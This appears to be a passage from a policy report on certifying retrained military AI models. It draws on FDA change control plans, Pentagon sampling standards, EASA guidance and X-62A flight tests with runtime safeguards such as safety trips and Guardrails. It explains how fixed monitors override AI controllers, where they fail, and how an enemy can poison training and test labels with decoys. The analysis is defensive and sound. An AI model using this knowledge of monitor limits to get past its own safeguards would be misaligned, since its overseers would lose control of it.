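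Spare drones protect against independent faults, but not against a bad model that they all share. Suppose a commander sends two drones to check the same road, and each has a 5 percent chance of being defective. If their faults are independent, the chance that both are defective is 0.25 percent. If the defect is in a model they share, the chance is still 5 percent, and both are likely to mislabel the same ambulance. A paint pattern that lets an enemy fool one drone will also fool every other drone with that model. Testing 59 drones with the same weights does not help certify the pipeline either, because they are a sample of one from it.

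The team could give each of ten different models to a separate group of 100 drones. If the models fail independently, the chance that the whole fleet is bad becomes negligible, but the chance that at least one group is bad rises to 40 percent. That may be acceptable for surveillance, where disagreement between groups can reveal a bad model, but not where a single mistake is intolerable. Releasing each new model to a few drones first also limits the damage, if someone checks their labels and the trial includes the conditions in which the model fails.

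### How the Pentagon samples ammunition

Armed forces have long accepted goods after testing only a sample. In lot acceptance sampling, an inspector tests items drawn at random from a lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the results. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, a Department of Defense standard from 1996, the inspector may accept a lot only if the sample contains no defective items. The Pentagon no longer supports the standard, but ASTM (2016) has republished it.

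The nearest military precedent for pipeline certification is the approval of manufacturing processes instead of their products. *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994) describes an effort to move the Pentagon from inspecting finished items to relying on a contractor's quality system and process controls. The conditions are demanding. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, a contractor can propose this route if it shows that a manufacturing process is understood, controlled and consistently producing good items. It may then reduce or drop sampling inspection, but the government can withdraw its approval if the process does not stay stable.

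The sampling rules define a lot narrowly. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) requires each lot to consist, as far as practicable, of items of a single type and composition, made under essentially the same conditions and time. *MIL-I-12822C(MU)*, a specification for rocket components, adds that a sample represents only the lot it came from and no earlier or later one. By this rule, 59 models trained on July's footage could support a claim about other models trained on that footage, but not about models trained on January's.

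For goods produced continuously, *MIL-STD-1916* similarly requires the contractor to inspect every unit at first and allows sampling after a set number of good units in a row. Full inspection resumes as soon as a defect turns up, production stops for more than three operating days, or the units no longer share one configuration and stable conditions. Under these rules, a pipeline that receives new data every week would never qualify for sampling.

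Sampling is not enough for the most dangerous faults, even in a stable factory. The 1989 standard defines a defect as critical if it is likely to endanger people or to stop a major item, such as a tank or aircraft, from doing its job. *MIL-STD-1916* requires automated screening or a fail-safe manufacturing step for every critical characteristic, unless the contract specifies otherwise, and uses sampling only to check that the screening works. A Navy specification for primers, *MIL-DTL-18714F (OS)*, likewise requires inspectors to check critical characteristics on every item. The equivalent for the vehicle model is to test every release at a gate and use repeated training runs to check that the gate works.

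An Army ammunition specification, *MIL-DTL-0045585E (AR)*, contains the gate calculation. It multiplies the highest defect rate in production by the share of defective parts that the inspection equipment wrongly accepts. The product must be below one in a million for each critical defect. In the drone example it is 5 percent times 10 percent, or 5,000 in a million. Contractors must also test the equipment on parts known to be defective, and the equipment must reject them all. The number of parts is 0.7 divided by the permitted error rate, or 700 parts for an error rate of 1 in 1,000. This test is easier to arrange for shells than for neural networks. Passing it is also weaker evidence than it looks, since equipment with exactly the permitted error rate would pass about half the time.

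One rule from the older standard does carry over well. Inspectors switch to a stricter sampling plan when they reject two out of five or fewer consecutive lots. The drone team's gate rejects 6.4 percent of models when everything is normal, so the chance of two or more rejections in a given five consecutive models is only 3.6 percent. If 30 percent of models turned bad, the chance would be 44 percent. Counting rejections would give the team a simple warning that the pipeline has changed, but only for faults that the gate can detect.

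### What the runs cost

Computing time is hardly an obstacle for small image models. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) logs 64 training runs on standard collections of small images, which took about 103 GPU-hours in total, or 1.6 hours each. At that rate, 59 runs take about 95 GPU-hours, and 2,995 runs take about two days on 100 GPUs. A detector for drone video would need more computing time, but 59 runs would probably still be feasible. Testing takes more resources than training if each model needs its own flights. If the model only labels frames, the team can film and label the winter footage once and run all 59 models on it.

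Repeating training 59 times is much harder with language models. Each pretraining rerun in the jailbreak experiments took 745 GPU-hours. At that rate, 59 runs of a model with one billion parameters would need about 44,000 GPU-hours. If a leading commercial model took three months to pretrain, 59 runs in sequence would take almost 15 years. Researchers therefore use fewer runs. Even if all five BERT pretraining runs in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* had been clean, they would support a limit of only 45 percent. Feng, Goodman and colleagues repeated only the last stage of training, but still went from 20 runs at 1.5 billion parameters to 19 at 7 billion and 8 at 32 billion. Eight clean runs support a limit of 31 percent.

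A military customer could still sample the training stage it controls by running it many times. Post-training the one-billion-weight models took about 30 GPU-hours, so 59 repeats would take about 1,800. The resulting limit would apply to only one set of pretrained weights and would not cover a new version from the supplier.

With small models, the team could repeat all 59 runs every Sunday on that week's data, so that the sample always matches the current footage. But a team that can stress-test 59 models a week can also stress-test the one model it is about to field, and that result is better evidence of how Monday's drones will behave than any limit on p. The repeated runs are then useful mainly for designing the gate, because they show how often the pipeline produces a bad model and supply real bad models to try the gate on.

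## Approving retraining in advance for medical devices and aircraft

Makers of medical devices also want to update their models without waiting for a new approval each time. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether they may sell a device by evaluating it at one point in time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA expects the device to stay largely unchanged afterwards and generally requires a further submission when it does change. But a manufacturer can describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

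### What a change control plan contains

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer needs no new submission for a change consistent with an approved plan, as long as the device keeps its intended use. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

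Section 515C also prevents updates from lowering the standard for later products. Many manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the maker of the older device has updated it under a plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before those updates.

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends the same three parts as the FDA's 2024 edition, which describes them as follows:

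- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria that it sets in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

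Most of the technical detail is in the protocol, which has four components. In the first, data management, the manufacturer explains how it will collect and label new data and keep the test data away from the model's developers. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. For the vehicle model, that would mean testing on footage from places that the training footage does not cover. The FDA also asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about it.

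The second component covers retraining. The manufacturer states which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or detected drift. It also has to justify any change to the model's architecture.

The third component is performance evaluation, for which the manufacturer specifies the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original guards against bio-creep, the gradual decline described earlier.

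In the last component, the manufacturer describes how updates will reach devices, what it will tell users, and how it will monitor performance afterwards. The FDA also asks whether there will be a way to return devices to an earlier version.

The protocol should state that if a new version misses its criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer will record the failure and not release the version. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The drone team's gate would need a cap on the number of retrained candidates, but the FDA does not recommend one.

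The guidance is not binding, but an authorized plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 edition also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

### How one lung model was updated

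Fibresolve is a model that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from chest CT scans. The FDA authorized the first version in 2024, together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how its developer, IMVARIA, produced a second version under that plan. IMVARIA kept the original network and added another that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The system combines the outputs of the two networks, or uses the original alone when the extra information is missing.

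The second version had to meet the same criteria as the first. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, had to be above 30 percent. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it clears, had to be above 80 percent. It also had to be non-inferior to the first version, meaning the data had to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more on either measure.

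IMVARIA tested both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. The first version flagged 34 of the 83 (41.0 percent) and the second flagged 37 (44.6 percent). Of the 217 other patients, the first version correctly cleared 188 (86.6 percent) and the second cleared 191 (88.0 percent). The 95 percent interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1 points, and the interval for specificity ran from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.7 points. The second version therefore passed, although the test did not show that it is better than the first.

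The two versions gave different answers for 10 patients, a churn of 3.3 percent. The totals imply that the second version was right about eight of the ten. The first version had an error rate of 26 percent across all the patients, so with that churn the second version's could be at most 29.3 percent, and it was actually 24 percent. Some of the agreement was automatic, because 29 patients had no lung measurement and got the first version's answer both times.

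Suppose instead that the second version had correctly cleared only 180 of the 217 patients, or 82.9 percent. This is above the 80 percent threshold, but the plan requires a statistical test, and passing it at the usual 5 percent significance level takes about 184 correct clearances. The version would fail, IMVARIA would record the failure, and hospitals would keep using the first version. Lowering the threshold would change the plan, which generally requires a new submission.

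The 10-point margin is wide for a model with a sensitivity of 41 percent. With enough test patients, a version whose true sensitivity was only 32 percent could pass, even though it would miss more than a fifth of the patients the old version would have found. The study also does not show what happens when new data arrive, because IMVARIA trained the new network on the same patients as the old one. Other limitations are that the test patients had already been used to validate the first version and that IMVARIA employees helped write the paper.

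### Who tests each version

In a change control plan, the FDA approves a process together with an acceptance test that each new version must pass. The manufacturer runs the test, and the FDA does not intend to re-review updates made under the plan when it considers later submissions.

The position is less clear for devices that update themselves. The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software retrains the model and installs the result automatically, and it suggests that manufacturers limit the range of such updates. Manufacturers also propose what will trigger a performance evaluation, and one of the FDA's examples is a fixed time interval. If a model changes continuously but is tested periodically, some versions could be used before anyone tests them individually.

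Most AI medical devices don't have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. Of these plans, 72 percent reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher rate for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 percent. The two counts are hard to reconcile because they would leave only 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 together.

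These studies count plans but not the updates made under them, and public records show little about how those updates performed. The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in October 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, but each entry is a marketing authorization, and an update under a plan does not need one. *AEGIS* adds that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, which is not a reportable event. Fibresolve is thus a rare published example, but it covers only testing before release.

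Other regulators are taking up the same idea. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalized a document on how to introduce such plans. The European Union's AI Act also requires no new assessment for changes that a provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

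### Learning assurance in aviation

Developers of conventional aviation software show that it is safe partly by tracing each requirement to the code that fulfills it. They can't do this with a neural network, because no particular group of weights corresponds to "recognize a truck". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposes an approach called learning assurance in its March 2024 concept paper. The applicant takes planned, systematic steps to find and correct errors in the data and the training, and to show that the trained model performs well enough on new inputs.

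The applicant first defines the conditions in which the model will operate and shows that the data represent them. It then documents the training and verifies the trained model on separate test data. Finally, the applicant converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verifies it again, since the conversion can change the model's behavior.

Under one of EASA's objectives, applicants should account for the trade-off between bias and variance when choosing a type of model, and provide evidence that the training process is reproducible. Bias is the error that remains on average over many training runs, and variance is how much the resulting models differ from one another. Because the objective mentions reproducibility together with variance, it seems to concern whether repeated training produces similar models, a looser standard than identical weights.

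Neither kind of reproducibility would be enough to certify a pipeline, because the next model will have different training data and may face different conditions. In another objective, EASA asks for an analysis of how stable the learning algorithm is when the training data change, which is closer to the evidence needed to certify a pipeline. But EASA wants this evidence to support a particular model, which the developer trains and freezes before use, not to approve that model's successors.

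### A vehicle detector for surveillance aircraft

In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried out a certification process on Air Sight, an experimental system much like the vehicle model. Air Sight detects and labels military and civilian vehicles in images from surveillance aircraft. The researchers trained it by fine-tuning YOLOv8, a widely used object-detection network.

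Sridhar and colleagues assessed Air Sight at Level D of DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. The levels run from A, for the most critical software, to E, for software with no effect on safety, and a failure at Level D has only minor consequences for the aircraft. This scale suits a passenger jet better than a military detector. If Air Sight labels an ambulance as a military truck, it could endanger the people inside without putting the aircraft at risk. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the detector's output may influence tactical decisions, and they cite this as a reason for a robust certification process.

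They gave the system a score out of 100 in four areas and combined the scores with fixed weights:

| Area | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Development, including the quality of the data | 78.2 | 30% |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 35% |
| Quality assurance, including monitoring after certification | 52.5 | 20% |
| Configuration management, including control of changes | 61.5 | 15% |

The weighted total was 74.7, which counts as "moderate assurance" on the researchers' scale. They concluded that Air Sight meets the criteria for Level D. This was their assessment of their own case study, not an aviation authority's decision.

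The lowest scores were in the areas that matter most for retraining. Sridhar and colleagues note that Air Sight had no structured process for updates after certification. They still gave change management 58 points, and its weight is so small that a score of zero would have lowered the total only to 72.5, which is still "moderate assurance". With a weighted average, good test results for the current model can make up for having no way to control the next one. The FDA's scheme does not allow this, because a new version that misses one of its criteria cannot be released even if it meets the others.

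The tests covered blur, noise and partly hidden vehicles, but the researchers deliberately left out adversarial scenarios, in which someone tries to fool the model. When they added random noise to the test images, the detector found 75 percent of the vehicles, and 79 percent of its detections were correct. The researchers considered the loss of performance minimal. But these results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an enemy, because camouflage is designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. The dataset's records also lacked some details of lighting and weather, so it is harder to tell whether the images cover winter.

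Sridhar and colleagues assume that the model stays fixed during operation. They propose periodic checks for drift, and recertification if accuracy falls below a threshold, the mission or environment changes substantially, or the data distribution or model architecture changes by more than 30 percent. The last trigger could miss serious problems. If a new type of vehicle appears in 5 percent of the frames, the overall distribution may change very little, even if the model mislabels that vehicle every time. Weekly retraining with the same architecture and slightly different footage might never reach 30 percent, so this trigger would not ensure full testing of the new models.

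### Using these schemes when an enemy can change the data

The schemes differ in what they certify:

| Scheme | What the approval covers | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | A device and a list of future changes, each with its own tests | The manufacturer tests the new version and may release it if it passes |
| EASA learning assurance | A frozen model, with evidence about its data and training | The new model needs evidence of its own |
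| Air Sight case study | A frozen model, with scores for the processes around it | Drift checks, and a new certification if a trigger applies |

None of them approves a pipeline and then accepts whatever it produces. The FDA's plan comes closest, and a military authority could adopt much of it. For the vehicle model, the authority could approve a list of permitted changes, set the thresholds before training, and require each new model to be compared with both last week's model and the one that went through the full test campaign. If a new model failed, the drones would keep the old one.

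The FDA's hypothetical examples also help show which changes such a plan should permit. In one, the maker of software that analyzes skin lesions may extend the software to new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but must make a new submission to use a thermographic camera. A drone team could similarly get advance approval for new daylight cameras of a known type but would have to apply again for a thermal sensor.

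A plan would be harder to follow in wartime, as another example shows. A manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to define the correct answers using a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer needs a new submission, even though the plan covered the retraining. The drone team would be in the same position when pickups start to carry mortars and analysts have to change how they label them. Diseases rarely force such a change within a week, but an enemy can do so repeatedly. Unless the plan had rules for adding and changing labels, the team would often have to seek a new approval.

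The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent anyone from maliciously adding or deleting data. An armed force needs such controls to protect its stored files, but an enemy can corrupt the data without access to the files by changing what the drones film. Suppose the enemy sets out dummy tanks and analysts label them as real. If the training and test frames both come from that battlefield, the model learns the mistake and the test counts it as correct. Keeping the test frames secret from the developers does not help, because the test labels are wrong too. Some of the test footage should therefore show scenes whose correct labels are certain, such as the army's own vehicles, decoys and camouflage on a training ground, although this footage can include only the tricks that the testers have thought of.

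Fibresolve's fallback to its old version would also give less protection in war. The old version is a reasonable substitute when a measurement is missing, because it never needed that measurement. But an old vehicle model is a good substitute only if the enemy's new camouflage does not fool it too. Two models trained on much the same footage may well share that weakness, so the team would also need a way to switch the model off and have people label the frames.

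The military would find it difficult to copy the FDA's openness. The FDA recommends that public documents summarize the planned changes, the test methods and the performance requirements, so that users understand what they are relying on. An enemy who read such a summary for the vehicle model would learn which conditions the tests leave out. The military would therefore have to keep much of the plan secret, so fewer people could notice a missing test.

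## Two Air Force aircraft whose models changed between flights

The US Air Force has flown new versions of an AI pilot within hours of updating them, far too soon for a full test campaign on each. Two of its programs guarded against bad updates in different ways. The team for the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a drone, restricted which parts of the software could change. The team for the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16, let the AI change quickly but kept it within fixed limits and put people on board who could take over.

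### Daily retraining for the XQ-58

King (2023) reports that in August 2023 neural networks flew an XQ-58A drone over a military test range off Florida, where it fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The Air Force Research Laboratory had trained the networks by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts its weights to score higher. The Pentagon's AI test manual excludes this method. Most of the training has to happen in a simulator because it takes millions of runs and an hour in an F-16 costs tens of thousands of dollars, as Bill Gray, the chief test pilot of the Air Force Test Pilot School, explains in a video quoted by the news site TWZ. Since no simulator matches the aircraft exactly, the first real flight is already a distribution shift.

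A 2023 report on a Pentagon test workshop describes a faster cycle for the XQ-58, in which the team collects data in flight and retrains on it. The interim goal was to retrain daily, but the team may not have achieved this or flown each day's model. The team planned to update perception models, which interpret sensor data, more often than the models that control flight behavior, and did not plan to let most behaviors adapt at all.

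If a behavior is kept fixed, earlier test results for it still hold, but only for the inputs those tests covered. If Tuesday's perception model places another aircraft 300 meters from where Monday's would have placed it, the same flight software may turn the drone in a different direction. The team would have to test each new perception model together with the fixed behaviors that depend on it.

### New agents within hours on the X-62A

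The X-62A's AI pilots are called agents because they choose actions, in this case flight commands. Two programs shared the jet for 12 test flights from December 1 to 16, 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). AFRL's agents fought a simulated opponent at long range. Agents from Air Combat Evolution, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, fought simulated opponents at close range. Engineers could switch between the two programs' software in minutes. AFRL's team could also fly an agent, update it with data from the flight, and fly the new version within hours. A program official said the jet's safety system was key to this speed.

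In September 2023, an AI agent flying an F-16 practiced dogfighting against a human pilot in another F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The software therefore changed a great deal between flights. These figures don't show how many times the model was retrained or how many different models flew, because retraining can replace every weight in a model without changing a line of code, and programmers can rewrite thousands of lines around a model without retraining it.

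The dogfights left little time to correct a mistake. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have hit each other in just over a second on a collision course. The testers started with defensive maneuvers before letting the agent attack nose to nose. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off at any time, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. Because the software kept changing, this is good evidence about those flights but weaker evidence about the next agent.

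### How the safety trips work

The X-62A's main automatic protection is much older than its AI. The Air Current reports that the jet's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, and that engineers proved the system in the late 1990s. When the Air Force upgraded the jet's computers in 2022 so that it could run machine learning models, it left the safety trips unchanged. They work in four steps:

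1. Before the flight, engineers set limits that are tighter than what the F-16 can withstand, which leaves room to recover.
2. During the flight, the system compares measurements from the aircraft with these limits.
3. When the jet approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software and stabilizes the aircraft.
4. A safety pilot takes over and flies the jet as an ordinary F-16.

The measurements are simple physical quantities. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) includes airspeed, roll rate, the angle at which the wings meet the air, and how far and how fast the control surfaces move. It also lists load factor, the force that makes a pilot feel several times heavier in a tight turn. None of these depends on how the agent was trained or why it chose a command.

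Gray told The Air Current that a trip can be disconcerting because the jet still seems to be getting into trouble before it slowly recovers. The school still rated all these test flights "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. That rating covers the danger to the aircraft and crew, not how well the agent fights.

The trips do not cover every danger, because a jet can fly straight toward another aircraft at a normal speed and angle without reaching any of the limits above. Hobbs and colleagues analyzed the hazards of a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly the X-62A or a Learjet into formation with another aircraft. They added a second automatic system to prevent collisions and keep the jet inside the test area. The safety pilot would back up that system and watch for problems that neither system monitors, such as losing sight of the lead aircraft.

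The plan also depends on favorable conditions that an armed force cannot set in a war. The aircraft would fly only by day, in clear weather, on preplanned routes and with no adversary. If anything unexpected happened, the pilots would take control and end the test.

### A limit that holds for any model

Safety trips are one kind of runtime safeguard, a separate, fixed mechanism that overrides a model when it leaves set limits during use. For some hazards, engineers can prove that such a safeguard works no matter which model is running. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) describes one such safeguard, Guardrails, and reports tests of it on the X-62A.

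A safeguard that checks only the jet's present altitude may act too late to keep it above a floor. A jet 300 feet above the floor and descending at 500 feet per second will reach it in 0.6 seconds. Guardrails therefore continually predicts what would happen if the jet began a backup maneuver immediately. In the flight tests, the maneuver was a turn of up to 180 degrees at constant altitude. The safeguard calculates how close the jet would come to each limit along the predicted path and takes the smallest margin. If that margin is positive, the maneuver should still keep the jet within every limit.

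As the margin shrinks, Guardrails gradually replaces the pilot's command with the backup command:

command sent to the jet = (1 - w) × pilot's command + w × backup command.

The weight w is exp(-c × margin) while the margin is positive, and 1 once it reaches zero. The constant c determines how late the safeguard intervenes. If c is 1, w is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 0.5 at a margin of 0.7. Suppose that, at a margin of 0.7, the agent commands a roll of 40 degrees per second toward a forbidden area and the backup maneuver calls for 20 degrees per second away from it. The jet then rolls toward the area at 10 degrees per second. At a margin of zero, the agent has no influence and the jet rolls away at 20 degrees per second.

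Singletary and colleagues prove that a jet that starts with a way out will always have one, provided that it moves as their equations predict. The pilot's commands don't have to be good, but they must vary without sudden jumps as the jet's position and motion change. In the earlier notation, the jet then stays within its limits for every model f = A(D, r), whatever the training data D and the random choices r. This is the strongest of the three claims a certificate could contain, and thousands of clean training runs could not establish it. The proof can cover models that don't exist yet because it doesn't depend on how a model is trained.

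For a hazard that the safeguard bounds in this way, an authority can certify the safeguard once, without certifying the training pipeline or fully testing each new model for that hazard. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced flight controllers, until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks directly. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the alternative, conventional testing of an autonomous controller, could take hundreds of billions of hours. Fighter jets already have a similar safeguard that uses no machine learning. It predicts when a jet is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

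### How far the proof can be trusted

In September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. In one test, Guardrails kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In others, it kept the jet out of a forbidden area that the pilot tried to roll toward. The load factor exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues had limited the command instead of the load itself, and the real jet responded in a more complicated way than their equations assumed.

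Even if the 14 tests were a random sample and all had finished without a failure, they would show only that the failure rate was no higher than 19 percent. Most of the confidence in the safeguard must therefore come from the proof, which depends on how accurate its equations are. The equations treat the jet as a single point and ignore wind. Retraining the agent does not affect their accuracy, but adding a heavy sensor pod could, so engineers would have to check the safeguard again after changing the aircraft.

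A human pilot stood in for an AI agent in these tests. A determined pilot is a demanding test, but an agent might issue rapid sequences of commands that a person never would. The closest evidence comes from a simulation of the X-62A in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), in which a related safeguard supervised a neural network on a collision course with another aircraft. Singletary and colleagues leave collision avoidance with Guardrails to future work.

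The quality of the agent still matters if the safeguard can fail. If the safeguard fails once in 10,000 activations and a good agent activates it once in 100 flights, a failure occurs about once in a million flights. If a retrained agent activates it once every flight, the rate rises to once in 10,000 flights. Counting activations in a simulator would be easy to add to the acceptance tests for each new agent.

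The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that runtime safeguards can work with any algorithm that meets their interface requirements. It also warns that it is difficult to define the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and check it in real time. The safeguard itself also needs to be verified. Certifying the safeguard once saves work only if it changes much less often than the models, as the X-62A's safety trips did.

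### Live sensors and new test jets

The early X-62A flights avoided a large part of the problem because the agents did not have to find their opponents. In the 2023 dogfights, the two jets exchanged data the entire time (TWZ, *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*), but an enemy will not send its position. As late as May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* listed real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries among the things missing from the X-62A's tests.

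The Air Force has since added a real sensor. In April 2026, in tests called HAVE HEAT, an agent used live data from an infrared pod to intercept a T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. This is an advance over simulated sensor data, but the T-38 was the intended target, and the agent had to find and follow it. The number of intercepts does not measure whether the agent could tell an enemy jet from an airliner.

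A parallel effort, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put an outside developer's agent on the jet and tested enhanced safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the teams finished all ground testing for both efforts within three months. The safeguards are changing too, so any new rules need the same scrutiny the old safety trips received.

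The X-62A is due to get a radar next. The Aviationist (2026) expects it to show whether agents can identify potential threats, as well as how they maneuver against them. The Air Force is also extending the approach to other jets. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced flights of an F-16 from a group converted for AI testing. A pilot can switch the jet between human and AI control, and the conversion left its core software unchanged. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), the Air Force received more than 30 proposals for X-62A tests in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, and safety pilots will stay on board.

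Operational drones will not have that last protection. TWZ reports that the Air Force hopes to field its first combat drones that fly alongside crewed fighters by 2030, using two newer types of aircraft instead of the XQ-58. With no pilot on board to take over after a safety trip, the automatic system would have to bring the drone into a state that it can maintain by itself, or keep it safe until a remote operator takes over. If an enemy jams the radio link, only the first option is possible.

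### Why the limits cannot tell a tank from an ambulance

A runtime safeguard can enforce a limit only if it can measure how close the aircraft is to breaking it. The table shows how this becomes harder to measure.

| Hazard | What the safeguard must know | Can it bound any model? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning too hard | The load on the aircraft | Yes, apart from small overshoots |
| Flying too low | Altitude and motion | Yes, if the instruments work |
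| Hitting a friendly aircraft | The other aircraft's position, which it can transmit | Yes, while the data link works |
| Hitting an enemy aircraft | A position that sensors and software must estimate | Only if the estimate is good enough |
| Labeling an ambulance as a tank | What the vehicle really is | No |

The enemy aircraft is a borderline case. The rule is still simple, because engineers can set a minimum distance. But if the safeguard and the agent get the distance from the same perception model, a bad update can give both the wrong distance. The safeguard needs its own source of information, such as a radar whose software does not change with each retraining.

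A runtime safeguard has no rule to enforce on the ambulance's label. To check the label, it would have to work out from the image what the vehicle is, which is the task the model was trained to do because no simple rule does it reliably. The drone can stay within its limits on height, speed and area and still label every ambulance as a tank. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, runtime safeguards ensure ethical deployment by enforcing predefined constraints, but this is true only of constraints that the safeguard can check.

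Fixed rules can still limit what happens after a wrong label. One rule could block a drone from releasing a weapon within a set distance of a known hospital, whatever its model outputs. This would protect an ambulance parked at the hospital but not one on the road. Another rule could require a person to approve every attack, and TWZ reports that the Air Force expects people to keep authorizing lethal attacks for the foreseeable future.

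Human approval reduces the harm from a bad model but doesn't limit it to a fixed amount. Suppose a model labels 20 of 1,000 ambulances as tanks and a reviewer catches 90 percent of the mistakes, leaving two. If a retrained model mislabels 300, a reviewer still catching 90 percent leaves 30. And if the drone shows people only suspected military vehicles, the reviewer can't correct the label on a tank that the model classified as a private car.

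A stronger safeguard would use a second vehicle model that engineers test in full and then freeze. The drone would report a tank only when both models agree. It could then mistake an ambulance for a tank only if the frozen model made the same mistake, so even a bad retraining could not push the rate of such mistakes above the frozen model's rate. However, the drone would also miss every tank that the frozen model misses, including new types that the retrained model has learned to recognize. The frozen model's error rate may also rise above the rate measured in testing after the first snow or a change in the enemy's camouflage.

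The XQ-58's safeguards are therefore weakest where its updates are most frequent. Flight behavior is easier to bound with simple limits, and most of it was not supposed to adapt. Perception models were to change more often, and an altitude floor or a safety pilot cannot make their labels correct. Fast updates on the X-62A show that armed forces can test new flight agents without endangering the aircraft, but they do not justify fielding a new model that labels vehicles without checking its labels.

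## What Pentagon test rules require when a model is retrained

Under the main Pentagon test rules, each program decides, within broad limits, which updates need new tests and how thorough those tests should be. The rules do not require a full test campaign for every retrained model, but they also do not let an authority approve a training pipeline once and then field its models untested.

The most detailed requirements are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI systems. In operational testing, independent testers check whether a system does its job in realistic conditions. The Pentagon has separate guidance for developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still working on the system.

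### Different models from the same data

Under the manual, test planning should take into account that training can yield "different models for the same set of training inputs over multiple training runs." The description is accurate, but the provision requires little. It appears in a list of things that testing "may include," and even planners who treat it as mandatory only have to consider the randomness. They could comply by training the vehicle model 59 times, training it three times, or explaining in writing why one run is enough. Three runs without a bad model would leave an upper limit of 63 percent on the share of bad models.

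The same list includes evaluating a model's variance and instability in operationally relevant conditions, including under attack. Testers also work with the program manager on contract terms that give them access to the developer's datasets, trained weights, settings and computing environment. With all of these, testers could rerun the training and measure how much the models differ themselves, instead of relying on the developer's account.

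Differential testing, one of the manual's example methods, suits retrained models well. Testers give the same inputs to similar programs and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. They could run ten retrained vehicle models on unlabeled winter footage and ask people to label only the frames on which the models disagree. This would expose cases where some models rely on shape and others on shadows, but it would miss a defect that all ten share.

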